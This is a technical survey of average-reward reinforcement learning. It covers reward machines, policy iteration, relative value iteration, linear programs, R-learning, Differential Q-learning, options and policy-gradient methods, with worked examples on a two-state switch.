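The two policies have limit averages γ and 1. This works for every γ with 0 ≤ γ < 1, so the designer cannot avoid the tie by choosing another discount factor. The answer in all four cells is no. The answer is also no in the blank temporal logic cells of the same four rows, since "from the second step on, always a" is true with probability 0 under the coin policy and 1 under the other.

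For stationary policies, the answer was yes, because the occupancies determine what the policy does in every state it visits, and therefore its long-run frequencies. A policy with memory can change its behaviour later, so an occupancy that mixes early and late steps does not determine those frequencies.

According to the same table, functions from runs to numbers can express every limit-average ordering of history-dependent policies. But some of these policies have no ordinary limit. The claim is true if the designer uses the expected lim inf of a run's averages, since the function can assign each run its lim inf.

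The claim is false if the designer uses the lim inf of the expected averages. The doubling-block policy and its mirror image both score 1/3, so a function from runs to numbers must assign their two runs the same value. The earlier policy, which tosses a fair coin to choose between them, would then tie with both, but it scores 1/2.

### Turning a discounted sum into a limit average

An ordinary limit average cannot reproduce every discounted ordering, but one that uses a randomized reward machine can. The machine outputs 0 until it stops, which happens with probability 1 − γ after each step. It then stores the reward for the step just completed and outputs that amount at every later step.

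The machine stops after step t, counting from 0, with probability (1 − γ)γᵗ, independently of what the agent does. Every run's average is the stored reward, so the policy's limit average is

(1 − γ) · E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ],

which is 1 − γ times its discounted sum. In the switch with γ = 0.9, "hold in 0, flip in 1" has a discounted sum of 8.2 from state 0, and this machine gives it a limit average of 0.82. The whole ordering is preserved, even among history-dependent policies. The machine needs one memory state for running and one for each possible reward.

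The same method works for the discounted rewards of another reward machine, if the new machine also tracks the original machine's memory. The method is mainly of theoretical interest, because it doesn't make the problem easier to learn. At γ = 0.99, the machine stores a reward after 100 steps on average, and everything the agent does afterwards is irrelevant. A single run also reveals only one randomly chosen reward.

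Reward machines are normally deterministic, but the papers cited here do not establish whether a deterministic one could do the same. The two arguments below, derived for this report, show that it cannot in general.

History-dependent policies are the easier case. Suppose the machine has k memory states, the environment has one state, and only action a earns a reward. Take k + 1 policies that each choose a exactly once, at a different one of the first k + 1 steps, and choose b at every other step. After those k + 1 steps, at least two policies have left the machine in the same memory state. They receive the same rewards from then on, so their limit averages are equal. But their discounted sums are different powers of γ, which differ whenever γ is positive.

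Stationary policies need a longer argument. The agent starts in a room where actions A and B keep it in place and X moves it permanently to a second room. Only A in the first room earns a reward, which is 1. If the agent chooses A and B with probabilities a and b, its discounted sum is a/(1 − γ(a + b)). Suppose that γ is between 0 and 1 and that some deterministic machine's limit average ranks stationary policies in the same order. It is enough to consider policies that eventually leave, so that a + b is below 1, and that always choose the same action in the second room:

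1. After the agent leaves, the machine sees the same transition forever and settles into a loop. The loop's average reward depends only on the sequence of A's and B's before the exit. The policy's limit average is the expected value of this loop average.
2. Policies that never choose A all have a discounted sum of 0, so they must tie. Subtract their common limit average from every reward, so that they score 0.
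3. Among policies that never choose B, the limit average is a power series in a. It must rise with a, so it has a first non-zero term, C(0)·aᵐ, for some whole number m of at least 1.
4. For small a, a policy with probabilities a and b has a discounted sum of about a/(1 − γb). It ties with a policy that never chooses B and chooses A with probability about a/(1 − γb). The first term of its limit average must therefore be C(b)·aᵐ, with C(b) = C(0)/(1 − γb)ᵐ.
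5. The machine has finite memory, so its response to a growing stretch of B's eventually repeats. Adding up the contributions of all possible stretches makes C(b) a ratio of polynomials in b. Its denominator is a product of factors of the form 1 − bˡ, where l is the length of a loop.
6. Two ratios of polynomials that agree for all b between 0 and 1 agree wherever both are defined. As b approaches 1/γ, which is above 1, the formula in step 4 grows without limit. The one in step 5 stays finite, because none of its factors is 0 there. This is a contradiction.

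Although b = 1/γ is not a possible probability, this does not affect the proof, because the last step only compares formulas. The proof shows that no deterministic machine works for this environment, so there is no general translation. It does not show that every environment lacks such a machine. In an environment with random transitions, a machine may be able to use some of them in place of coin flips.

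Deterministic reward machines with limit averages can therefore express every limit-average and LTL ordering of stationary policies, but not every discounted one. If the machine can randomize, it can express every ordering of all three kinds.

### The missing condition for multichain environments

The other main gap is that, in a multichain environment, the limit average of an ordinary, memoryless reward function may be unable to express a policy ordering even if the ordering satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. This is because stationary policies cannot attain some mixtures of long-run frequencies.

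Adding the missing mixtures gives an exact condition. For a fixed starting distribution, take the set of all weighted averages of the deterministic stationary policies' frequency vectors. This set contains the frequency vector of every stationary policy, because for every reward function one of the deterministic policies is optimal. An ordering of stationary policies is a limit-average ordering exactly when it extends to an ordering of the whole set that satisfies the axioms. The proof is the same as in the unichain case.

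This condition is hard to use because the designer has to find a suitable ranking of mixtures that no stationary policy can produce. In the earlier example, where two rooms have different scoring rules, each room's ordering satisfies the axioms by itself, and the conflict appears only when one compares score differences across the rooms. Designers lack a condition they can check using only the frequencies that stationary policies attain.

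## Finding the best policy when states fit in a table

After a designer chooses an objective, a program has to find a policy that scores well on it. If the environment has few enough states and actions, the program can keep a table with one number for each state or state-action pair. Planning algorithms calculate these numbers from known transition probabilities, while learning algorithms estimate them from the transitions the agent experiences.

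### Howard's policy iteration

Howard published policy iteration in 1960, when he introduced the average-reward setting itself, according to the history in Wan, Naik and Sutton's *Learning and Planning in Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2020). The method starts from any deterministic policy and repeats two steps:

1. **Evaluate:** solve the evaluation equation for the policy's gain g and its biases h.
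2. **Improve:** in each state, switch to the action with the highest expected reward plus expected bias of the next state. If the current action ties for the highest, keep it.

It stops when no action changes.

The worst policy of the two-state switch, "flip in 0, hold in 1", has a gain of 0.2. Its biases differ by 1, so we can set h(0) = 1 and h(1) = 0. The improvement step compares the following numbers.

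| Choice | Reward plus expected next bias | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Hold in 0 | 1 + 0.8 × 1 | 1.8 |
| Flip in 0 | 1 + 0.2 × 1 | 1.2 |
| Hold in 1 | 0 + 0.2 × 1 | 0.2 |
| Flip in 1 | 0 + 0.8 × 1 | 0.8 |

The new policy, "hold in 0, flip in 1", is the best one. A second round gives a gain of 0.8 and the same difference in bias, so no action changes and the method stops.

In every state in the table, the new action's total exceeds the old action's by 0.6. The gain increases by the long-run average of this surplus under the new policy, so here it rises from 0.2 to 0.8. The surplus is never negative, so in a unichain environment the gain never falls from one round to the next.

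In a multichain environment, the method uses the pair of evaluation equations that give each state its own gain. It first selects actions that lead to states with a higher gain, and uses the biases only to choose between actions that tie on gain. Step 2 keeps the current action if it is among the best, because a program that breaks ties at random can switch forever between equally good policies.

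### Relative value iteration

Each evaluation step solves a system with one equation per state, which is slow when there are many states. Value iteration avoids this by sweeping through the table and replacing each state's value with the highest available sum of reward and expected next value. Without discounting, the values grow by about the gain on every sweep. Relative value iteration subtracts the new value of a fixed reference state from all values after each sweep. In the switch, with state 1 as the reference and all values starting at 0, the two methods give these results:

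| Sweep | Plain values of states 0 and 1 | Relative values of states 0 and 1 | Amount subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.8 and 0.8 | 1 and 0 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 2.6 and 1.6 | 1 and 0 | 0.8 |

The relative values converge to the biases, and the subtracted amount converges to the gain. Only the difference between the two states' values affects the choice of action, and the plain values eventually grow too large for 32-bit floating-point numbers to store that difference accurately. Once the values reach about 16 million, neighbouring floating-point numbers are 1 apart, which is as large as the difference should be.

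Subtraction does not help if the environment is periodic. Suppose the agent must switch between two states at every step, with a reward of 1 in the first and 0 in the second. With the second state as the reference, the relative values alternate between (1, 0) and (0, 0). The subtracted amount alternates between 0 and 1 instead of converging to the gain, which is 0.5. Both oscillate forever because the total reward over n steps depends on whether n is odd or even.

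The remedy is to move each value only part of the way. The algorithm computes how much a full sweep would change each value, subtracts the reference state's change, and applies half of the result. In the example, the first sweep would change the values by 1 and 0, so they become 0.5 and 0. The next would change both by 0.5, which is the gain, so the relative values stay the same.

*On Convergence of Average-Reward Q-Learning in Weakly Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (Wan, Yu and Sutton, 2024) credits the first relative value iteration to White in 1963 and this partial-step version to Schweitzer in 1971. Platzman proved in 1977 that the partial-step version converges whenever the highest gain is the same from every starting state.

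The changes in a full sweep also show how far the calculation has progressed. If the highest gain is the same from every state, it always lies between the smallest and largest change. In a periodic environment, the changes can swap between states from one sweep to the next without getting closer together. For the two locked rooms, they stay at 1 and 0 because the rooms have different gains.

### A linear program over long-run frequencies

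A linear program finds the best policy without any sweeps. Its unknowns are the long-run frequencies d(s, a) of each state–action pair:

maximise Σ d(s, a) · r(s, a)

subject to Σ d(s′, a) = Σ d(s, a) · P(s′ | s, a) for every state s′,

with no frequency below 0 and a total of 1.

The constraints are the balance equations again, with a separate frequency for each action. For the switch, they require the agent to leave each state equally often:

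0.2 × (hold in 0) + 0.8 × (flip in 0) = 0.2 × (hold in 1) + 0.8 × (flip in 1).

In the solution, the agent holds in state 0 on 80% of steps and flips in state 1 on the other 20%, for a gain of 0.8. As before, the policy in each state chooses actions in proportion to their frequencies there.

Every linear program has a dual, a second program whose solution proves that the first is optimal. Here the dual asks for the smallest g for which some biases satisfy

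g + h(s) ≥ r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · h(s′) for every state and action.

With g = 0.8, h(0) = 1 and h(1) = 0, the left side is 1.8 in state 0 and 0.8 in state 1. The policy-iteration table gives the right sides as 1.8, 1.2, 0.2 and 0.8, so all four inequalities hold and no policy can have a gain above 0.8.

The linear program is especially useful when the designer sets limits as well as rewards. Suppose flipping wears out the switch, so the agent may flip on at most 10% of steps. This adds one linear constraint. The best frequencies are then 65% for holding in state 0, 25% for holding in state 1 and 10% for flipping in state 1. In state 1, the agent therefore flips with probability 0.1/0.35, or 2/7. Its gain is 0.65. The only deterministic policy that satisfies the limit is "hold in both", with a gain of 0.5.

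In a multichain environment, this simple program can put all the frequency in the best room even if the agent starts in another room and cannot leave it. The designer can detect this by checking whether the agent can reach the states with positive frequency from its starting state. The multichain version adds variables that track how the starting distribution flows into each recurrent class.

### Schwartz's R-learning

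All of these methods need the transition probabilities. Q-learning does without them by estimating its discounted values from experience. Schwartz (1993), in *A Reinforcement Learning Method for Maximizing Undiscounted Rewards*, adapted it to limit averages and called the result R-learning. A companion paper, *Thinking Locally to Act Globally* (1993), describes the steps. The agent keeps a table Q and a gain estimate G, all starting at 0. After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and arriving in s′, it updates the table:

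Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · [ r − G + max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a) ].

If a is now the greedy action in s, meaning the one with the highest value, it also updates the gain estimate:

G ← G + β · [ r + max Q(s′, ·) − max Q(s, ·) − G ].

Here α and β are step sizes between 0 and 1.

Schwartz explains the idea with a Q-learning agent whose rewards average zero. Its values don't tend to rise or fall, so it doesn't need a discount factor to keep them finite. Subtracting the gain from every reward makes the average zero. In ordinary Q-learning with γ close to 1, the values climb slowly towards the gain divided by 1 − γ. Errors during this climb, which Schwartz calls ramping, can hide the differences between actions.

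Subtracting G also penalizes wasted time. An action that earns nothing and leaves the agent where it was has a net reward of −G, where G is what the agent could have earned on an average step. If the environment changes and a new action becomes better, trying it raises G and so lowers the values of the old actions. The agent therefore switches sooner than a discounted one would.

The agent updates its gain estimate, G, only on greedy actions because G is meant to describe the greedy policy without exploration. In the switch, suppose the values are already correct. Then r + max Q(s′, ·) − max Q(s, ·) averages 0.8 for the greedy action in either state and 0.2 for the other action. An agent that takes the other action on 10% of steps and updates G on every step would estimate 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, which is the gain of its exploring behaviour, while the greedy policy's gain is 0.8.

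Schwartz gave no proof of convergence, and neither did Singh, who derived further algorithms in *Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Average-Payoff Markovian Decision Processes* (1994). According to the section *Model-free Learning With Average Reward* in a 1996 survey, R-learning seems to have convergence problems in some environments.

### Mahadevan's study and the problem of exploration

*Average Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Mahadevan, 1996) tested R-learning on a grid world with random movements and on a simulated robot, varying the step sizes and the amount of exploration. R-learning was quite sensitive to how the agent explored, and it could fall into limit cycles, in which the agent repeats a suboptimal loop of states. With careful tuning, it outperformed Q-learning on both tasks. These results support the limit average as an objective more than they support R-learning as a method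 to use without careful tuning.

The paper also surveyed the algorithms known at the time and became a standard reference. Wan, Naik and Sutton still recommend it as a survey, and it is the 1996 study that Subramani and colleagues cite.

An agent that never explores can get stuck on a policy that isn't the best. Suppose it starts in the first of two connected rooms. Staying in the first room earns 1 per step, staying in the second earns 2, and crossing earns 0. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, the agent's first "stay" raises that action's value to 0.5 while the value of crossing is 0, so it stays again. The value of staying rises to 2 and G settles at 1, half the highest gain. The updates shrink to zero, just as they would if the agent had found the best policy.

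A stable gain estimate is therefore weak evidence of success. Repeating the training with different random seeds and starting states is more informative. If the highest gain is the same from every starting state but G settles at different levels in different runs, some runs are stuck.

### Relative-value Q-learning and the first proofs

R-learning estimates the gain separately from the values, so nothing ties the overall level of the values to G. If G is 0.1 too low, the values rise by about 0.1α per update until G catches up. Abounadi, Bertsekas and Borkar removed this second estimate in 2001. Their algorithm, RVI Q-learning (for "relative value iteration"), calculates the gain estimate directly from the table:

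Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · [ r − f(Q) + max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a) ].

The reference function f can be the value of one chosen state-action pair, the highest value in the table or the mean of all values. It keeps the overall level of the values from drifting. If every value is too high by 10, f(Q) is also too high by 10, so the next updates push the values down.

The 2001 paper gave the first convergence guarantees for this family of algorithms. As Wan, Yu and Sutton describe them, the conditions were:

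- **Environment:** unichain, with at least one state that is recurrent under every policy.
- **Reference function:** adding a constant to every value must raise f by the same constant. The function must also be smooth enough and scale in proportion to the values.
- **Step sizes:** the step size for a pair depends on how often the agent has updated that pair. The step sizes must add up to infinity, their squares must have a finite sum, and they must shrink in a regular way. After n updates, 1/n, 1/(n log n) and (log n)/n all qualify.
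- **Update frequency:** each pair's share of the updates must stay above some positive level, and the updates must be spread evenly over time.

Discounted Q-learning converges under much weaker conditions. The agent must update every state-action pair infinitely often, however unevenly, and each pair can have its own random step-size sequence. The average-reward conditions are stricter because the average-reward update is not a contraction. Under these stricter conditions, the table as a whole behaves roughly as if the agent updated all pairs together.

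The last condition fails if the agent gradually stops exploring. The agent then updates its non-greedy pairs ever more rarely, so their shares fall to zero and the proof no longer applies. Exploring at a fixed rate, with step sizes proportional to 1/n, satisfies the condition if the agent's behaviour eventually stabilises and it keeps reaching every pair.

### Differential Q-learning

The designer still has to choose f, and a poor choice makes learning slow. Wan, Naik and Sutton showed this on a queuing task with ten servers. Customers arrive with priorities of 1, 2, 4 or 8, which are also the rewards for serving them. The agent accepts or rejects the customer at the front of the queue. The task has 88 state–action pairs, and they tried each one as the reference, with 30 runs of 80,000 steps per setting.

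Accepting everyone gives a reward of about 2.2 per step, and the best policy gives close to 2.7. RVI Q-learning did well when its reference was accepting a customer of priority 4 or 8 with two servers free, which happens often under good policies. It did poorly with references in which all ten servers are free, which is rare, so the agent seldom updates its gain estimate. To choose a good reference, the designer would have to know which states a good policy visits, which is a large part of what the agent is supposed to learn.

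Their alternative, Differential Q-learning, has no reference function. It computes one error and uses it twice:

δ = r − G + max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a)

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · δ

G ← G + η · α · δ

where η is a positive constant.

Unlike R-learning, this algorithm can also update G on exploratory actions. The correct values satisfy the optimality equation for every action, so the average error is 0 even for a bad action. In the switch, for example, if the best action in state 1 has value 0, the correct values in state 0 are 1 for holding and 0.4 for flipping. For a flip in state 0, r + max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a) then averages 1 + 0.2 × 1 − 0.4 = 0.8, which equals the gain.

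Two updates worked by hand show the difference. All estimates start at 0, with α = 0.5, β = 0.25 for R-learning and η = 0.5 for Differential Q-learning. The agent first holds in state 0, earns 1 and stays there. It then explores by flipping, earns 1 and lands in state 1.

1. For the hold, δ = 1 − 0 + 0 − 0 = 1. Both algorithms set Q(0, hold) to 0.5 and G to 0.25.
2. For the flip, δ = 1 − 0.25 + 0 − 0 = 0.75. Both algorithms set Q(0, flip) to 0.375. R-learning leaves G at 0.25, because holding still has the higher value. Differential Q-learning raises G by 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75, to 0.4375.

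The values in the table now add up to 0.875, and η times this total is 0.4375, which equals G. The two are always equal if all estimates start at 0, because each update changes G by η times the change in the total. Differential Q-learning is therefore RVI Q-learning with η times the sum of all values as its reference function. Wan, Naik and Sutton proved convergence by extending the 2001 theory to functions of this kind, which rise by a fixed multiple of any constant added to every value in the table.

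On the queuing task, Differential Q-learning did well over a wide range of settings, and the best α did not depend on η. But extreme settings cause problems. With η = 0.01 in the switch, G can reach 0.8 only when the four values add up to 80, so they must climb to an average of 20, even though the values of the two actions in each state differ by only 0.6. A long, steady rise in all the values is a sign that η is too small. Wan, Naik and Sutton warn that an η of 1 divided by the number of state-action pairs, which makes f the plain mean, is often much too small in large problems.

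If ηα is too large, G overshoots. With one state, one action, a reward of 1, η = 3 and α = 0.5, successive values of G are 0, 1.5, 0.75 and 1.125. The swings shrink here, but they would grow without limit if ηα stayed above 2. Step sizes that shrink over time eventually stop the oscillation.

### Weaker conditions on the environment

The convergence theorem for Differential Q-learning replaced the unichain condition with two others. The environment must be communicating, and the values that solve the optimality equation must be unique apart from a constant added to all of them. The second condition fails if an optimal policy can settle in either of two separate regions and travelling between them loses so much reward that no optimal policy keeps visiting both, as in the earlier example of two equally good rooms with an open door. Wan, Yu and Sutton consider such situations common in practice.

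Their 2024 paper removed the uniqueness condition and covered all weakly communicating environments. The estimates still converge to the set of solutions of the optimality equation, but may not settle on one. In the open-door example, the two rooms' values may keep shifting slightly relative to each other after the gain estimate has converged. Acting greedily on any solution in the set is still optimal, so a designer who sees values moving should check whether G and the policy have stopped changing before concluding that learning has failed.

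Yu, Wan and Sutton (2025), in *Average-reward reinforcement learning in semi-Markov decision processes via relative value iteration*, then proved that the estimates converge to a single solution under extra conditions. The step sizes must have the form 1/(An) or 1/(An ln n) with a large enough constant A. For the first form, each pair's share of the updates must also approach a fixed limit quickly enough. The solution the agent reaches depends on its random experience. The proof also covers more reference functions, roughly any that strictly increase when the same amount is added to every value.

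| Result | Environment | Where the values end up |
|---|---|---|
| Abounadi, Bertsekas and Borkar, 2001 | Unichain, with a state recurrent under every policy | One solution |
| Wan, Naik and Sutton | Communicating, with values unique up to a constant | One solution |
| Wan, Yu and Sutton | Weakly communicating | A connected set of solutions |
| Yu, Wan and Sutton | Weakly communicating, with extra conditions on step sizes and updates | One solution, which varies between runs |

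An environment is communicating exactly when an agent that gives every action a positive probability in every state keeps returning to every state. Checking this requires only a list of the possible transitions.

The older proofs also had a gap in showing that the estimates stay bounded, which a convergence proof must do first. According to Yu and colleagues, the 2001 paper relied on an unproved statement for this step, and the later papers on Differential Q-learning argued it incorrectly. The same three authors supplied the missing theory in *Asynchronous Stochastic Approximation with Applications to Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2024), so the theorems still hold, but they depend on the newer proofs.

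### Actions that take different amounts of time

An assembly robot may need thousands of small joint movements to position one part. It can learn more efficiently by choosing between longer routines such as "grasp" and "move". Researchers call such a routine an option. It consists of a policy for the small actions and a rule for when to stop. An environment whose actions vary in duration is a semi-Markov decision process.

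The objective is now reward per unit of time. If an option earns a total of r and lasts ℓ steps, the error becomes

δ = r − G · ℓ + max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, o),

where o is the option. Recall the agent that chooses between two five-step loops, one earning 1 and the other 2. With G at the best gain of 0.4, the first loop earns 1 − 0.4 × 5 = −1 relative to the average and the second earns 2 − 2 = 0, so the agent prefers the second. Subtracting G only once would favour slow options, because their extra steps would cost nothing.

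An agent can update an option's value either once, when the option ends, or after each action within it. Wan, Yu and Sutton proved that versions of both methods converge in weakly communicating problems. In a 2025 paper, Yu and colleagues generalised the first method. Their version estimates the options' average durations from data, so the designer does not need to know them.

*Non-asymptotic Convergence of Average-reward Q-learning with Options* (Saha, Deb and colleagues, 2026) gives the first bounds on the error after a finite number of updates. It shows that a long enough series of updates brings two sets of values closer together, even though a single update may not. The theorems also cover reward machines, but they assume that the problem is unichain and that every pair is updated at once. The bounds therefore do not apply to the multichain problems that the general translation of temporal-logic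 goals usually produces.

Researchers do not all agree on how to estimate the gain when durations vary. SMART, an algorithm from 1999, divides the total reward so far by the total time. Shtossel, Shaham and colleagues (2026), in *A Harmonic Mean Formulation of Average Reward Reinforcement Learning in SMDPs*, argue that old data slow its response to a changing environment. They propose a modified harmonic mean of the reward rates of individual steps, and report better results than earlier algorithms on a two-state problem and on Bitcoin trading.

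When the environment is stable, the correct estimate of the limit average is total reward divided by total time. An agent that earns 9 in one hour and 1 in the next has earned 5 per hour, while the harmonic mean of 9 and 1 is 1.8. The harmonic mean gives the correct average speed, 26.7 km/h, for a car that drives equal distances at 20 and 40 km/h, but it does not give the limit average in general.

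### Learning in multichain environments

All the learning algorithms described so far keep one gain estimate for the whole environment. Suppose a simulator lets Differential Q-learning update two locked rooms equally often, and the reward is always 1 in the first room and 0 in the second. The errors are 1 − G in the first room and −G in the second, so G settles near 0.5, which is neither room's gain. The first room's value then rises by about 0.5α at each update, and the second room's falls by the same amount. Groups of values that move apart at a steady rate are a sign that the rooms have different gains.

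An agent learning from a single run would enter one room, find the best policy there and never learn whether the other room was better, so it would not show this symptom. Learning which room to choose requires several runs or a simulator.

*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* gives a method that needs a simulator but makes no assumption about recurrent classes. It solves a series of discounted problems. In round k, it calls any discounted learning algorithm that can guarantee a nearly optimal policy with high probability, using these settings:

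- **Discount factor:** 1 − 1/k
- **Permitted error in the discounted sum:** 1/k
- **Permitted probability of failure:** 1/k²

In the earlier example, plan A gives a reward of 1 at every step, and plan B gives 0 for five steps and 1.2 from then on. In round 27, A's discounted sum is higher by about 0.17, so a successful call returns A. In round 28, B's sum is higher by 0.014, but the permitted error is 0.036, so the call may return either plan. In round 29, B's sum is higher by 0.20, which exceeds the permitted error of 0.034. From that round on, every successful call returns B.

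The general proof has the same structure. If one deterministic policy has a lower gain than another, its shortfall in the discounted sum grows roughly in proportion to k, while the permitted error shrinks. There are finitely many deterministic policies, so after some round only policies with the highest gain are within the permitted error. Some calls may fail, but the failure probabilities 1/k² add up to about 1.64, so with probability 1 only finitely many calls fail. After both that round and the last failure, every policy the method returns is optimal.

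The published lemma is false as stated because it allows any stationary policy, including randomised ones. In the two-room example where staying in the first room earns 1 and leaving is permanent, the discounted algorithm could return a policy each round that leaves with a tiny probability, which shrinks from round to round. Each policy's discounted sum would be within the permitted error, but its limit average would be 0. The result holds if the discounted algorithm returns deterministic policies, which algorithms that plan with an estimated model can normally do.

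Combined with the translation from temporal logic, the method can learn an optimal policy for any LTL or ω-regular goal in the limit, but its output doesn't show when it has succeeded. In the earlier example of a three-stage climb, a discounted agent prefers to wait until γ exceeds about 0.999, so the method would output a policy of waiting for roughly the first thousand rounds and then change it. A long period without changes therefore doesn't prove that the policy is optimal. Each round is also harder than the last, although reusing estimates of the transition probabilities can save effort.

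*Policy Gradient Algorithms in Average-Reward Multichain MDPs* instead adjusts the action probabilities directly. Its guarantee compares the result only with positive policies, which give every action a nonzero probability. This can be a serious restriction. In the two-room example just described, every positive policy has a gain of 0, while the best policy has a gain of 1.

Yu and Heidt avoid discounting altogether. Their algorithm needs to know which transitions are possible, but not their probabilities. Imagine a robot on a plateau with a steep slope that leads down into one of two valleys, from which it cannot return. The algorithm has four phases, the last three of which run at the same time:

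1. **Divide the environment.** Using a decomposition due to Bather, the program finds the regions where the agent can stay and move around freely. Here they are the plateau and the two valleys.
2. **Learn within each region.** RVI Q-learning estimates the highest gain available to an agent that stays there. Suppose the gains are 0.6 on the plateau, 1 in the first valley and 0 in the second.
3. **Decide where to stay.** The program treats each region as a single state, where the agent can stop and collect the region's gain or take an exit. Ordinary Q-learning for total rewards solves this smaller problem. If the slope leads to each valley with probability 0.5, going down is worth 0.5 and the robot should stay on the plateau. If it leads to the first valley with probability 0.7, going down is worth 0.7 and is the better choice.
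4. **Assemble a policy.** In regions where it is best to stay, the agent follows the policy from phase 2. In the others it travels to the chosen exit.

Yu and Heidt prove that, with probability 1, the estimated gains converge to the highest gain from each state, and every policy the algorithm produces after some finite time has that gain. Until then, the decision to stay or leave can flip back and forth if the two options are close, because it depends on gain estimates that are still changing.

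The algorithm can also choose a low-reward route to an exit, since rewards along the way do not affect the gain. Yu and Heidt therefore add two variants. One approximately solves the full optimality equations, and the other is designed to find a nearly bias-optimal policy. In their experiments, both consistently collected more reward than the basic version before the agent settled into its final region.

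The algorithm can overestimate a policy's gain if the list of possible transitions is incomplete. Suppose the robot has a one-in-a-million chance per step of slipping into the second valley, and the list omits this transition. Phase 1 then treats the plateau as a place where the robot can stay forever, and the algorithm assigns staying a gain of 0.6. The true gain is 0 because the robot is certain to slip eventually. Yu and Heidt suggest that a program could learn the list through exploration, but a finite sample may miss a transition this rare.

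## Learning a limit average with neural networks

A table of values works only if the agent can visit every state many times. A walking robot, whose state consists of dozens of joint angles and speeds, almost never returns to exactly the same state. Its program has to estimate values with a function, usually a neural network, that also covers states it has not seen. The network's parameters affect the estimates for many states, so an update for one state also changes the estimates for others.

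### Values known only up to a constant

The simplest approximation describes each state by a few numbers, called features, and estimates its bias as a weighted sum of them. A table is the special case with one feature per state. Temporal-difference (TD) learning adjusts the weights so that each state's value moves towards the reward plus the next state's value.

With a neural network, as with a table, the limit-average update is not a contraction and determines the values only up to an added constant. According to Tian and colleagues, the first convergence proof for linear features removed this free constant by assuming that no choice of weights gives every state the same non-zero value. This assumption excludes tables, because setting all of a table's weights to the same non-zero number gives every state that value. Later proofs allowed tables, but they either let the answer vary between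 runs or gave an error bound that grew with the number of features.

Their 2026 algorithm uses the fact that the biases, weighted by long-run frequencies, average to zero. It follows two independent runs of the same policy. Suppose that the first run moves from state s to s′ with reward r while the second is in state u. In a table, the update has two parts:

1. Add α · [ r + V(s′) − V(s) ] to V(s).
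2. Subtract α · [ r + V(s) ] from V(u).

For "hold in 0, flip in 1" in the two-state switch, the two parts cancel on average only when the values equal the biases, 0.2 and −0.8. With a single run, u would always equal s, so the two parts would add up to α · [ V(s′) − 2V(s) ]. The reward would cancel out, and the values would shrink to zero. Tian and colleagues also give a more complex version that needs only one run.

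The amount of data their main algorithm needs grows with the square of the problem's difficulty. Earlier bounds that covered both tables and linear features grew with the fourth power of the difficulty, although the papers measure difficulty in slightly different ways. The proofs are about evaluating a fixed policy with linear features, so they do not cover neural networks.

### The policy gradient and its step size

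Policy-gradient methods adjust the action probabilities directly. They rely on the advantage of an action, which is how much better it is than the policy's usual behaviour in that state:

A(s, a) = r(s, a) − g + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · h(s′) − h(s), with the sum over all s′.

If a new policy π′ spends a share f′(s) of its time in state s, then

J(π′) − J(π) = Σ f′(s) · π′(a | s) · A(s, a), with the sum over all s and a.

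The agent cannot observe f′ before it tries the new policy. For a small change, it can use the old shares f instead, because the advantages average to zero under the old policy and the error is of second order. This gives the average-reward policy gradient:

∇J = Σ f(s) · ∇π(a | s) · A(s, a).

The policy "hold in both" has a gain of 0.5 and spends half its time in state 1, where flipping has an advantage of 1.5. If the agent flips in state 1 with probability x, the gain predicted from the gradient is 0.5 + 0.75x.

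| x | Predicted gain | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.575 | 0.565 |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 0.714 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 0.8 |

The last prediction is higher than the largest reward. It doesn't account for the agent spending less time in state 1 the more often it flips there.

Trust-region methods therefore limit how far the policy moves in one update. The best known is TRPO (trust region policy optimisation), which Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2015 to maximise discounted sums. Its theory guarantees that the improvement is at least the predicted amount minus a penalty for changing the policy. Multiplying this bound by 1 − γ puts discounted sums on the scale of averages, and the penalty then has a factor of 4γε/(1 − γ), where ε reflects the size of the advantages. The factor is 396ε at γ = 0.99 and 3,996ε at γ = 0.999. The predicted improvement stays finite, so the guaranteed improvement falls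 to minus infinity as γ approaches 1.

Zhang and Ross (2021), in *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion*, proved this and derived a bound that stays finite:

J(π′) − J(π) ≥ predicted improvement − 2 · (K − 1) · m · D.

Here D is the average distance between the two policies' action probabilities, and m is the largest value, across states, of the average size of the advantages under the new policy. K is the largest value of Kemeny's constant under any policy. This constant is the expected number of steps to reach a state drawn at random according to the long-run shares, and it is the same from every starting state. The bound assumes that every policy keeps visiting every state.

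In the switch, K is 3.5, and the guaranteed improvement for the example is 0.75x − 3.75x². This peaks at 0.0375 when x = 0.1, where the actual improvement is 0.065. Above x = 0.2, the bound no longer guarantees an improvement, even though the actual improvement is largest, at 0.3, when x = 1. The bound is much looser in environments where the agent moves slowly between states. If the probability of leaving each state could fall to 0.001, K would be 501.

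Zhang and Ross consider the penalty impractical to calculate in large problems. Their practical algorithm, ATRPO, adapts TRPO to average rewards. They report that it significantly outperformed TRPO on the hardest tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator for robots. In *Average-Reward Soft Actor-Critic* (2025), Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues report that none of the older average-reward methods, including ATRPO, meaningfully learned the Walker2d, Ant and Humanoid tasks. They ran the older methods with the settings from the original papers on revised versions of the tasks, which may have put those methods at a disadvantage.

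### Actor-critic methods that reuse old data

ATRPO discards its data after each round of updates. Off-policy methods keep past transitions, often a million of them, and learn from random batches. Soft actor-critic (SAC), a discounted off-policy method from 2018, trains a critic network to estimate the values Q and an actor network to choose actions. It also rewards the agent for acting randomly, which encourages exploration.

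Two groups have adapted SAC to limit averages. Hisaki and Ono (2024), in *RVI-SAC*, built on RVI Q-learning, and Adamczyk and colleagues call their version ASAC. In both, the critic moves towards the target

r − G + Q(s′, a′) − τ · log π(a′ | s′),

where G estimates the gain including the bonus, the actor chooses a′, and τ sets the size of the bonus. The actor moves towards choosing each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/τ). Adding a constant to every Q leaves these probabilities unchanged, so the undetermined constant does not affect the policy. Both papers prove that, with exact values, this step never lowers the gain including the bonus.

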